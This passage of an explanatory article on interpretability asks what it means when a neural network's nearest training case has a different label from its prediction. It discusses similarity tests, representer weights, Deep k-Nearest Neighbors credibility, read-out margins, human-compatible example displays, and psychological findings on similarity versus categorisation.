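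In the miniature network, the new case at $(4, 3)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the B case at $(3, 4)$ and 0.95 with the A case at $(9, 3)$, so the B case is the most similar. Using the gradients of the read-out instead changes the scores to −0.96 and 0.95, so the A case ranks first. No B case could rank first here, because all the representations in this network have positive cosines with each other, which makes the score negative for every B case and positive for every A case.

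With more than two classes, a case with a different label can also score above zero. Suppose the network gives a new case probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 for three classes, and gives a training case annotated with the second class 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. The third class is the second most probable for both, and the cosine of their residuals is about 0.34. A training case annotated with the first class and given probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 would have a cosine of 1, so the first factor is still much higher for the matching label.

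The logistic regression model that Hanawa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 shows how much the labels contribute. Its accuracy was 35%. For 26% of test images, the training image with the most similar pixels had the label the model predicted. Using the cosine of gradients instead raised this to 100%. Both measures compare the same pixels, so the entire improvement comes from $\cos(r,r')$.

The identical class test checks whether a measure selects a case with the predicted label. Gradient similarity already uses that label in its calculation, like the earlier distance with 10 added for different labels. Its score of 0.996, against 0.888 for representations, therefore doesn't show that gradients measure resemblance better.

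A similarity measure that uses the labels can still pick a case with a different label if it depends on vector length. The dot product of gradients had an average success rate of only 0.701. Influence functions, which estimate how much removing a given training case would raise the loss on a test case, averaged 0.372, and a version of them that cancels the lengths reached 0.779.

### The identical subclass test

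A second test removes this advantage. Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned each class in a dataset to one of two new classes and trained models on the new labels only. For test cases that a model classified correctly, they checked whether the most similar training case came from the same original class. If "cat" and "frog" are both in new class A, and the training case most similar to a photograph of a cat is a frog, the result fails the test even though the new labels match. The gradient formula contains only the new labels, so matching them is not enough for it to pass.

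The average pass rate for the cosine of gradients fell to 0.753. In the last hidden layer, cosine similarity scored 0.636, Euclidean distance 0.631 and the dot product 0.284. Cosine similarity over all hidden layers, joined into one vector, scored 0.738.

However, the gradient average covers 13 models, and six of them are logistic regressions, which have no hidden layer to compare. On the seven networks alone, the cosine of gradients averages about 0.72 and the cosine over all hidden layers about 0.74, so gradients have no clear advantage over representations on this test when the comparison uses every hidden layer. Gradients still do better than the last hidden layer alone, which averages about 0.63 on the same networks, no higher than the cosine of the raw inputs.

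The contrast is largest for MobileNetV2. When Hanawa and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10's ten classes, the nearest image in its last hidden layer nearly always had the predicted label. After training with the ten classes merged into two, the nearest image came from the right original class only 32% of the time. Choosing at random within the right merged class would give about 20% if each contained five original classes. With cosine similarity over all hidden layers, the nearest image came from the right original class 71% of the time, so the network did represent differences between original classes, such as cats and frogs, but mostly in its earlier layers.

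This fits the earlier account of neural collapse. A nearest neighbour with the predicted label may therefore have little else in common with the new case. The last layer retains some information about the original classes, and putting classes into two random groups creates an unusually artificial task. But ordinary classes also contain subgroups, such as breeds of dog.

### Larger pretrained models

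There appears to be no published nearest-case agreement rate from 2025 or 2026 for a large pretrained model. The closest recent work is *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), which extends the identical class test to language models further trained on new examples. It checks whether the training examples ranked highest for a test example share its label, such as the dataset it came from or whether the text is safe. This is a different measurement because it compares two annotations and doesn't use the model's own prediction.

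GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model, did better on the safety labels than the paper's own method, AirRep, which did better than LoGra, a gradient-based method. The paper attributes AirRep's weaker result to a lack of harmful content in its training data. Whether neighbours share a label can therefore depend on whether the representation was trained on data that involved the relevant difference.

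*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) looks up a case's nearest neighbours in several pretrained models and measures how much the lists overlap. Two models could have no neighbours in common even if every neighbour had the same label. They could also share all their neighbours and still predict different labels, because each model has its own read-out.

An older study covers larger image classifiers. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. For each image, they ranked the others by distance and recorded the position of the first one with a different annotated label. This position averaged about 6 in the logits of ResNet-50, which had 76% accuracy, and about 14 in those of ViT, which had 81%.

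These averages do not show how often the nearest neighbour had a different label, because a few images deep inside a cluster can raise an average a lot. But at two earlier layers of ResNet-50, the average position was at most 1.25. Since the lowest possible position is 1, at least three quarters of the images must have had a nearest neighbour from another class.

The position of the first image from another class also varied between classes that the network classified about equally well. Kotyan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on a smaller set, with 80 images in each of 16 broad classes. The first image from another class ranked about 46th for aeroplanes, which the network classified with 100% accuracy, and about 12th for bicycles, which it classified with 97.5% accuracy. They caution that their measure does not indicate accuracy, because a class split into several tight clusters can still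 be easy to classify.

### Prediction as a weighted vote

All these rates concern one neighbour, or a group of neighbours with equal votes. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proves that a network's logits can also be written exactly as a weighted vote over the entire training set, if the read-out has no offsets and is trained with a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on its weights.

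The proof starts where training has settled, so that the gradient of the average loss plus the penalty is zero. For $n$ training cases and the cross-entropy loss, this means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_{ic} - \mathbf{1}[c = y_i])\,h_i + 2\lambda w_c = 0,$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ on training case $i$. Solving for the weights gives

$$w_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_{ic} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[c = y_i] - p_{ic}}{2\lambda n}.$$

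The read-out's weights are thus a weighted sum of the training representations. Taking the dot product with a new case's $h$ gives its logit:

$$z_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\,(h_i \cdot h).$$

Each term is a dot-product similarity times a weight. The weight $\alpha_{ic}$ is positive if $c$ is the training case's label and negative otherwise. A training case that resembles the new one therefore raises the logit of its own label and lowers the others.

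With two classes, subtracting B's logit from A's leaves one weight per training case, positive for A cases and negative for B cases. Suppose the case most similar to the new one is a B case with similarity 0.9 and weight −0.5, and three A cases have similarity 0.4 and weight 0.5. The total is

$$0.9 \times (-0.5) + 3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.45 + 0.60 = +0.15.$$

The total is positive, so the predicted label is A. The B case has the largest single effect, but the three A cases together outweigh it.

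The five-case example works in the same way. Its read-out direction, $(0, 1)$, equals 0.48 times the A case at $(0, 1)$, plus 0.4 times the A case at $(1, 1.2)$, minus 0.1 times the B case at $(4, -0.4)$. These weights were chosen by hand to give the right sum, not learned in training. For the new case at $(4, 0.4)$, the three contributions are 0.19, 1.79 and −1.58, which add up to 0.40, the difference between the new case's logits. The B case is the nearest neighbour and pushes strongly towards B, but the two A cases together outweigh it, so the new case is labelled A.

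The vote uses dot products, the measure that did worst in the last hidden layer on the identical class test. The two are compatible because the test uses only the largest dot product and ignores the weights, while the logit adds up every case's contribution. A training case whose long vector gives it a large dot product may have almost no weight if the network already gives its label a probability close to 1.

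The largest weights go to the training cases that the network fits worst, including mislabelled ones. Yeh and colleagues swapped the labels of 40% of the images in a set of CIFAR-10 automobiles and horses, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. They simulated a person checking the images with the largest weights first and correcting their labels. This found about as many errors as checking them in the order given by influence functions, and test accuracy recovered faster.

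In another of their examples, a network labelled an antelope "deer". Many of the training images that most lowered the score for "antelope" showed an antelope together with another animal and had the other animal's label. Similar cases with a different label can therefore help cause a wrong prediction.

The theorem holds exactly only when training has converged, and ordinary training usually stops before that. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues leave $h$ unchanged and refit the read-out with the penalty to reproduce the original outputs. On a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the weighted sums had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's output probabilities. The algebra guarantees a perfect match once the refit has converged, so the result mainly confirms that the refit came close enough to convergence.

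A more serious limitation is that the method considers only the final layer's representation, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. Training cases also shaped the earlier layers that compute $h$, and the weights do not include this influence. The vote also depends on the coordinates. Changing them alters the dot products and the size of the penalty, so refitting the read-out after such a change generally gives the training cases different weights.

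Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, use a related formula in which the training labels appear directly. They approximate the network by a linear regression, whose prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\hat y = \sum_i s_i\, y_i, \qquad s_i = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1} x_i,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The inverse matrix plays a part like that of $\Sigma^{-1}$ in whitened distance, so in this basic form the weights $s_i$ do not depend on the coordinates.

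Kim and colleagues rank the training cases by the size of $s_i$ and by how many hidden units are either active for both the training case and $x$ or inactive for both. They then switch the labels of the highest-ranked cases, retrain the network and check whether its prediction for $x$ changes. In tests on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets common in fairness research, they found that switching a small share of the labels was enough to change some predictions, including some for cases far from the decision boundary. The linear regression only roughly approximates the network, but retraining directly tests whether the chosen labels matter.

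## What a neighbour with a different label shows about a prediction

Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", but the nearest training image in the network's penultimate layer is annotated "normal". The conflict has at least six possible causes. The X-ray may be close to the decision boundary. The neighbour's annotation may be wrong. A feature irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the make of the scanner, may dominate the distance. The neighbour may be a hub, an image that is among the nearest neighbours of many different images. The X-ray may be so unusual that even its nearest neighbour is far away. The prediction may also be wrong.

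### Telling the causes apart

The neighbour's label doesn't show which of the six causes applies, so each one needs its own check. Several checks use held-out cases, which are labelled cases kept out of training.

| Possible cause | What to check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | Distance from the case to the decision boundary | Much smaller than for most held-out cases |
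| Wrong annotation | The neighbour's predicted label in a network trained without it, and an expert's opinion | Both differ from the annotation |
| Dominant irrelevant feature | Neighbours and logits before and after editing the feature in the input | The neighbours change but the logits barely do |
| Hub | How often the neighbour appears in other cases' lists of neighbours | Many times more often than average |
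| Unfamiliar input | Distance to the nearest training case of any class | Larger than for almost all held-out cases |
| Wrong prediction | An independent diagnosis | It differs from the predicted label |

A quicker check on the annotation is to run the neighbour through the original network. If the network also labels it "pneumonia", the prediction conflicts only with the neighbour's annotation. If the network labels it "normal", the annotation could still be wrong, because networks can memorise wrong labels, as the Wide-ResNet trained on random labels did. Retraining without the neighbour avoids this problem.

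Many features are hard to edit in an input, so one can instead split the distance to the nearest case with the predicted label into a part along the read-out direction and a part perpendicular to it. In the five-case example, the nearest A case is 0.8 from the new case along the read-out direction and 3 perpendicular to it. About 93% of the squared distance therefore comes from a coordinate that the read-out does not use.

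The same example shows why looking for a single cause can be a mistake. The new case, at $(4, 0.4)$, is nearest to a B case partly because of the irrelevant first coordinate and partly because it is close to the boundary. The conflict needs both conditions, since an A case becomes the nearest if we either divide every first coordinate by 10 or move the new case away from the boundary to $(4, 3.3)$.

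Whether the prediction is wrong depends on the patient's lungs, so no calculation inside the network can determine it. A wrong prediction also does not rule out any of the other causes.

### From neighbour labels to a credibility score

Papernot and McDaniel designed a method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) that turns conflicts between labels into a score. It works with a network that has already finished training:

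1. Store every training case's representation at every layer, along with its annotated label.
2. For a new case $x$, find the $k$ training cases with the highest cosine similarity at each layer. A hashing technique narrows the search to a short list of candidates.
3. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not $j$. This count is the nonconformity, $\alpha(x, j)$.
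4. Compute the same count for a calibration set of held-out cases, using each case's annotated label.
5. Convert $\alpha(x, j)$ into a p-value, $p_j(x)$, which is the share of calibration cases with a nonconformity at least as high.
6. Output the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is the confidence.

For example, take three layers and five neighbours per layer. Of the 15 neighbours, nine have label A, five have B and one has C. The nonconformity is then 6 for A, 10 for B and 14 for C. Suppose ten calibration cases have scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Two of them are at least 6, one is at least 10 and none is at least 14, so the p-values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The output is A, with a confidence of 0.9 but a credibility of only 0.2. The neighbours support A more than B or C, but in eight of the ten calibration cases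 the correct label had more support than A has here.

With $L$ layers and $k$ neighbours per layer, the nonconformity of label $j$ is $Lk$ minus the number of neighbours that have that label. The output is therefore the most common label among all the neighbours, apart from ties. It can differ from the network's own prediction, which isn't used to choose it. Calibration affects only the scores. It allows for the normal mixing of classes in early layers, because the calibration cases have mixed neighbours there too.

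In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on small image datasets, using 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Replacing the network's own prediction with the neighbours' vote barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB, a set of 43 classes of traffic signs. On geometrically altered images and images from classes absent from training, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* reports a credibility below 10%, while the networks' softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. Images altered to fool the network also got low credibility. Attackers who took the method into account often had to change what an image visibly showed.

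Papernot and McDaniel wanted low credibility to mean that a prediction is almost always wrong, but p-values don't work that way when new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The correct label then gets a p-value of 0.1 or less for up to about 10% of the new cases. On MNIST, the method misclassified 0.9% of images, so if a tenth of the images had a credibility of 0.1 or less, at most 9% of that tenth could be wrong. In the paper's own plots, accuracy followed the softmax probability more closely than it followed credibility. Papernot and McDaniel respond that the softmax probability was nearly always above 0.8, while credibility used the whole range.

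The score also doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. Even an input unlike any training case has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and they may all share a label, so an unfamiliar input can still have high credibility. Low credibility can reveal some unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't distinguish them from borderline ones, since both can have neighbours with mixed labels.

Part of the paper's reasoning conflicts with earlier examples. The paper argues that when a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved the input closer to the wrong class. But if the new case in the five-case example is really a B, the network mislabels it A even though its nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer are B cases. The error then comes from the read-out. The argument also depends on inputs starting out near their own class, but on CIFAR-10 the image with the most similar pixels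 usually belongs to a class other than the predicted one.

### How well a conflict predicts an error

Cohen and colleagues' results for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 allow a rough test of neighbour conflict as a warning. The neighbours' vote conflicted with about 29 of the 10,000 predictions. Such a conflict raised the chance of an error from about 6% to about two thirds, but it caught only about 20 of the roughly 560 errors. (The percentages behind these estimates are rounded, so the counts are approximate.)

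Checking for neighbours with a different label misses many errors because a well-trained network tends to place a misclassified image among images of the class it wrongly predicts, as the studies of neural collapse found. Neighbours whose labels match the prediction are therefore weak evidence that it is right, especially in the last layer of a large network.

Looking at earlier layers could catch more errors, as Papernot and McDaniel intended. Su and colleagues later found some support for this, since the nearest-mean rule at early layers recovered the right class for some of their altered images. But early layers also mix the classes for ordinary images, so checking them would cause false alarms.

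### The same neighbours with different read-outs

A neighbour with a different label might suggest that a small change to a case would change its label. Gemou and colleagues used two other measures to predict this: the distance to the boundary and the distance to the 20th-nearest stored case of the runner-up class. A single stray neighbour can't make the second distance small.

Their search moved each representation in steps that raised the runner-up's logit, within a fixed radius of the starting point. With a linear read-out, the search follows a straight line in the direction of the runner-up's weights $w_c$. The shortest route to the boundary between the two classes runs along $w_c - w_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted label, so the search can miss a label change within its radius. In the miniature network, the case at $(4, 3)$ is 0.71 from the boundary, but the search moves it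 along $w_B = (0, 1)$ and reaches the boundary only after a distance of 1, so it would fail with a radius of 0.8. Gemou and colleagues therefore present the search as a standard test for comparing models, not as a way to find the smallest possible change.

On MNIST, two encoders (pretrained networks that supply the representations) differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the share of searches that changed the label. Differences in the scale of their representations could explain part of this gap, because the search radius was the same for all encoders on a dataset. Doubling every representation and halving the weights applied to it doubles every distance to the boundary without changing any labels.

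The units can't explain differences between read-outs trained on the same representations. Gemou and colleagues retrained the read-out from different random starts for 23 combinations of dataset and encoder. The median gap between the highest and lowest success rates within a combination was 22 percentage points, with a range from 6 points for one encoder on chest X-rays to 59 points for a pair of encoders on film posters and plot summaries. Accuracy varied by at most 3 points in all but one combination.

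These gaps may depend partly on how long training ran. A linear read-out trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so different random starts give different results only if training stops before reaching it. The size of the weights may also matter. Halving all weights and offsets leaves the boundary in place but halves each step, so a search with a limited number of steps covers less distance. The ranking of encoders changed little when Gemou and colleagues switched to Adam, whose step size depends much less on the size of the gradient, but they don't report the same check for the read-outs.

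The five-case example shows the effect without any search. Adding an offset to A's logit makes $z_A - z_B$ equal to the second coordinate plus the offset. Each offset in the table gives all five training cases the correct label.

| Offset | Label of the new case | Its distance to the boundary | Two nearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | A | 0.7 | B at 0.80, B at 1.41 |
| 0 | A | 0.4 | B at 0.80, B at 1.41 |
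| −0.3 | A | 0.1 | B at 0.80, B at 1.41 |
| −0.5 | B | 0.1 | B at 0.80, B at 1.41 |

The neighbours are the same in every row, but the new case can be close to the boundary or fairly far from it, and with an offset of −0.5 there is no conflict. The neighbours' distances and annotated labels alone therefore cannot distinguish these read-outs. Explaining why a prediction conflicts with its neighbours also requires the margin, which depends on the read-out.

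Gemou and colleagues tested only linear read-outs on frozen encoders. They also note that a change to a representation may not match any realistic change to the input, so even if the X-ray's representation can be changed enough to change its label, the new representation may not correspond to a possible X-ray.

### Similar cases as an aid to people

People who are shown a network's nearest cases compare them by eye, since they can't see the representations. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing the nearest cases helps people classify images, and whether it helps more if the network also learns which images look alike to people.

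To collect judgements of similarity, they showed crowdworkers a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They gathered 4,000 answers about butterflies and moths and 2,000 about chest X-rays. The network then learned from the labels and the answers together by minimising

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} -\ln p_y(x) \;+\; (1-\lambda) \sum_{(r,+,-)} \max\big(\lVert h_r - h_+ \rVert - \lVert h_r - h_- \rVert + 1,\; 0\big).$$

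The left sum is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the right sum, $h_r$ represents the reference image, $h_+$ the image that people chose and $h_-$ the other one. A term in this sum is zero when the chosen image is closer to the reference than the other image is, by at least 1. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5, which gives the two sums equal weight.

Other crowdworkers then classified test images with the help of two training images, one from each class, without seeing the network's prediction. The table shows how often they were right. The butterfly and moth test had about 30 people per condition, and the X-ray test used the same set-up.

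| Training images shown | Network | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random image from each class | None | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest image from each class | Labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest image from each class | Labels and human similarity | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other | Labels only | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other | Labels and human similarity | 97.8% | 90.0% |

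For butterflies and moths, the nearest images from the ordinary network were worse than random ones, although the network itself classified 97.5% of images correctly. This may be because each class contained two species. Hanawa and colleagues found in their subclass test that a network trained only on broad labels can place different subgroups close together, so the nearest butterfly may be of the wrong species. The nearest moth may be one that is unusually easy to confuse with a butterfly.

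Adding human judgements improves accuracy a lot, but the difference was much smaller when people compared the networks' images directly. They saw each network's nearest image of the predicted class and chose the one that looked more like the test image. For butterflies and moths, they chose the image from the network trained on human similarity judgements 53% of the time. For X-rays they chose it 52% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The improved accuracy may therefore come largely from the images of the other class, which this comparison left out.

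The people had no medical training, and even the best examples left them far below the X-ray network's own accuracy of 97.3%. The experiment measures which examples help more, but not whether examples are better than showing the predicted label alone. The last two rows of the table pair the nearest image of the predicted class with the farthest image of the other class, which steers people towards the prediction even when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues used this arrangement to compare representations, and they warn that it could make people rely on the network too much.

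People's judgements of similarity don't always follow the label either. Some crowdworkers said an image from the wrong class looked more like the reference. In simulations that used drawings of invented insects and a formula in place of human judgement, removing such answers from the training data improved the simulated decisions.

The simulations also tested whether the answers just gave the network more information about labels. In one setting, ordinary training gave 89.7% correct decisions. Adding comparisons generated from the labels alone lowered this to 72.3%. Adding comparisons between two images of the same class, which reveal nothing about the label, raised it to 96.0%.

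### When people separate similarity from category

The psychologist Lance Rips argued in 1989 that people can judge an object to be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. A round object 3 inches across is halfway in size between a US quarter (about 1 inch) and a small pizza (5 inches). People tended to judge such an object more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, since pizzas vary a lot in size and quarters don't.

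In *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* (2002), Stewart and Chater describe how Rips asked people for the largest size in the category of smaller objects and the smallest size in the category of larger ones. He then told them about an object whose size was halfway between the two, and explained how he had chosen that size. People asked which category the object belonged to tended to choose the one with more variation, while people asked which category it was more similar to tended to choose the one with less.

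Stewart and Chater's experiment shows why both answers can be reasonable. Each stimulus was a circle with a dot on its edge, and the two categories differed only in the dot's position. Positions had a standard deviation of 11 degrees in the tight category and 28 degrees in the wide one. The test dot was 28 degrees from the nearest example in each category.

With eight examples per category, the example nearest the gap is typically about 1.4 standard deviations from its category's mean. The test dot is then about 43 degrees from the mean of the tight category and 67 degrees from the mean of the wide one. But 43 degrees is 3.9 standard deviations in the tight category, while 67 degrees is only 2.4 in the wide one. If both categories follow a bell curve and are equally common, the ratio of their likelihoods is

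$$\frac{\frac{1}{28}\, e^{-2.4^2/2}}{\frac{1}{11}\, e^{-3.945^2/2}} \approx 53.$$

The dot is closer to the tight category but about 50 times as likely to come from the wide one. A classifier with a cross-entropy loss is trained to match such probabilities, so it should choose the wide category here even if most of the nearby training cases belong to the tight one. Unequal spread is therefore another possible cause of a conflicting neighbour, and in this case the conflict isn't a defect. One can check for unequal spread by dividing the distance to each class mean by that class's spread.

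People don't always choose the more likely category. When Stewart and Chater showed the examples one at a time, people put the test dot in the tight category, in line with similarity. When the difference in spread was more obvious, people chose the wide category. In further experiments that varied the relative spread, people's choices shifted in ways that neither similarity nor likelihood could explain.

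Psychologists also disagree about how general Rips's result is. Smith and Sloman (1994) found the split only when people had to put the reasons for their choice into words. In *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity*, knowing how an object's features cause one another affected category judgements much more than similarity judgements, even without that requirement. Nosofsky and Johansen argue in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization* that a single model based on similarity to stored examples can account for many such splits. Such models add up the similarities to all the stored examples, much as in the weighted vote described earlier, so the nearest example's category can lose.

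Rips's result shows that people can judge an object most similar to one category but most likely to belong to another, without being wrong in either judgement. A neighbour with a different label therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in a network. Categories could still have something to do with similarity.

### Whether a conflicting neighbour is a failed explanation

A neighbour with a different label is a poor reason for a prediction. "This X-ray shows pneumonia because it resembles that one" makes sense only if the other X-ray also shows pneumonia. Hanawa and colleagues built their identical class test on this requirement that the labels match.

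An easy way to meet the requirement is to search only among training cases with the predicted label. Liu and colleagues define justification by examples this way. In the five-case example, the search would return the A case at $(1, 1.2)$, which is 3.10 from the new case, and leave out the two B cases at 0.80 and 1.41. A person who saw only the A case would not know that closer cases had a different label. The search finds a matching example for any label that has at least one training case, even if the label is wrong, so the example is no evidence that the prediction is right.

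Showing the conflicting neighbour can warn people about uncertainty, a use that Liu and colleagues mention for similar-looking cases from other classes. The earlier bound on distances supports this use when the neighbour also has a different predicted label, because a close neighbour then means that the boundary is close too. The warning is much weaker if only the annotation differs or if the neighbour is far away. Even a nearby neighbour gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and one can compute that distance directly from the logits and weights.

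The two positions are compatible. A neighbour with a different label is not a reason for the predicted label, but it can still be good evidence that the prediction was a close call or that the distance measures something irrelevant to the label. Hiding the neighbour makes the explanation look better but removes that evidence. A fairer display would include the nearest case of each class, both distances and the margin. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study saw neither the distances nor the prediction, so the study doesn't show whether people would correctly interpret a conflict between the neighbour's label and the prediction or trust whichever image looked more similar.
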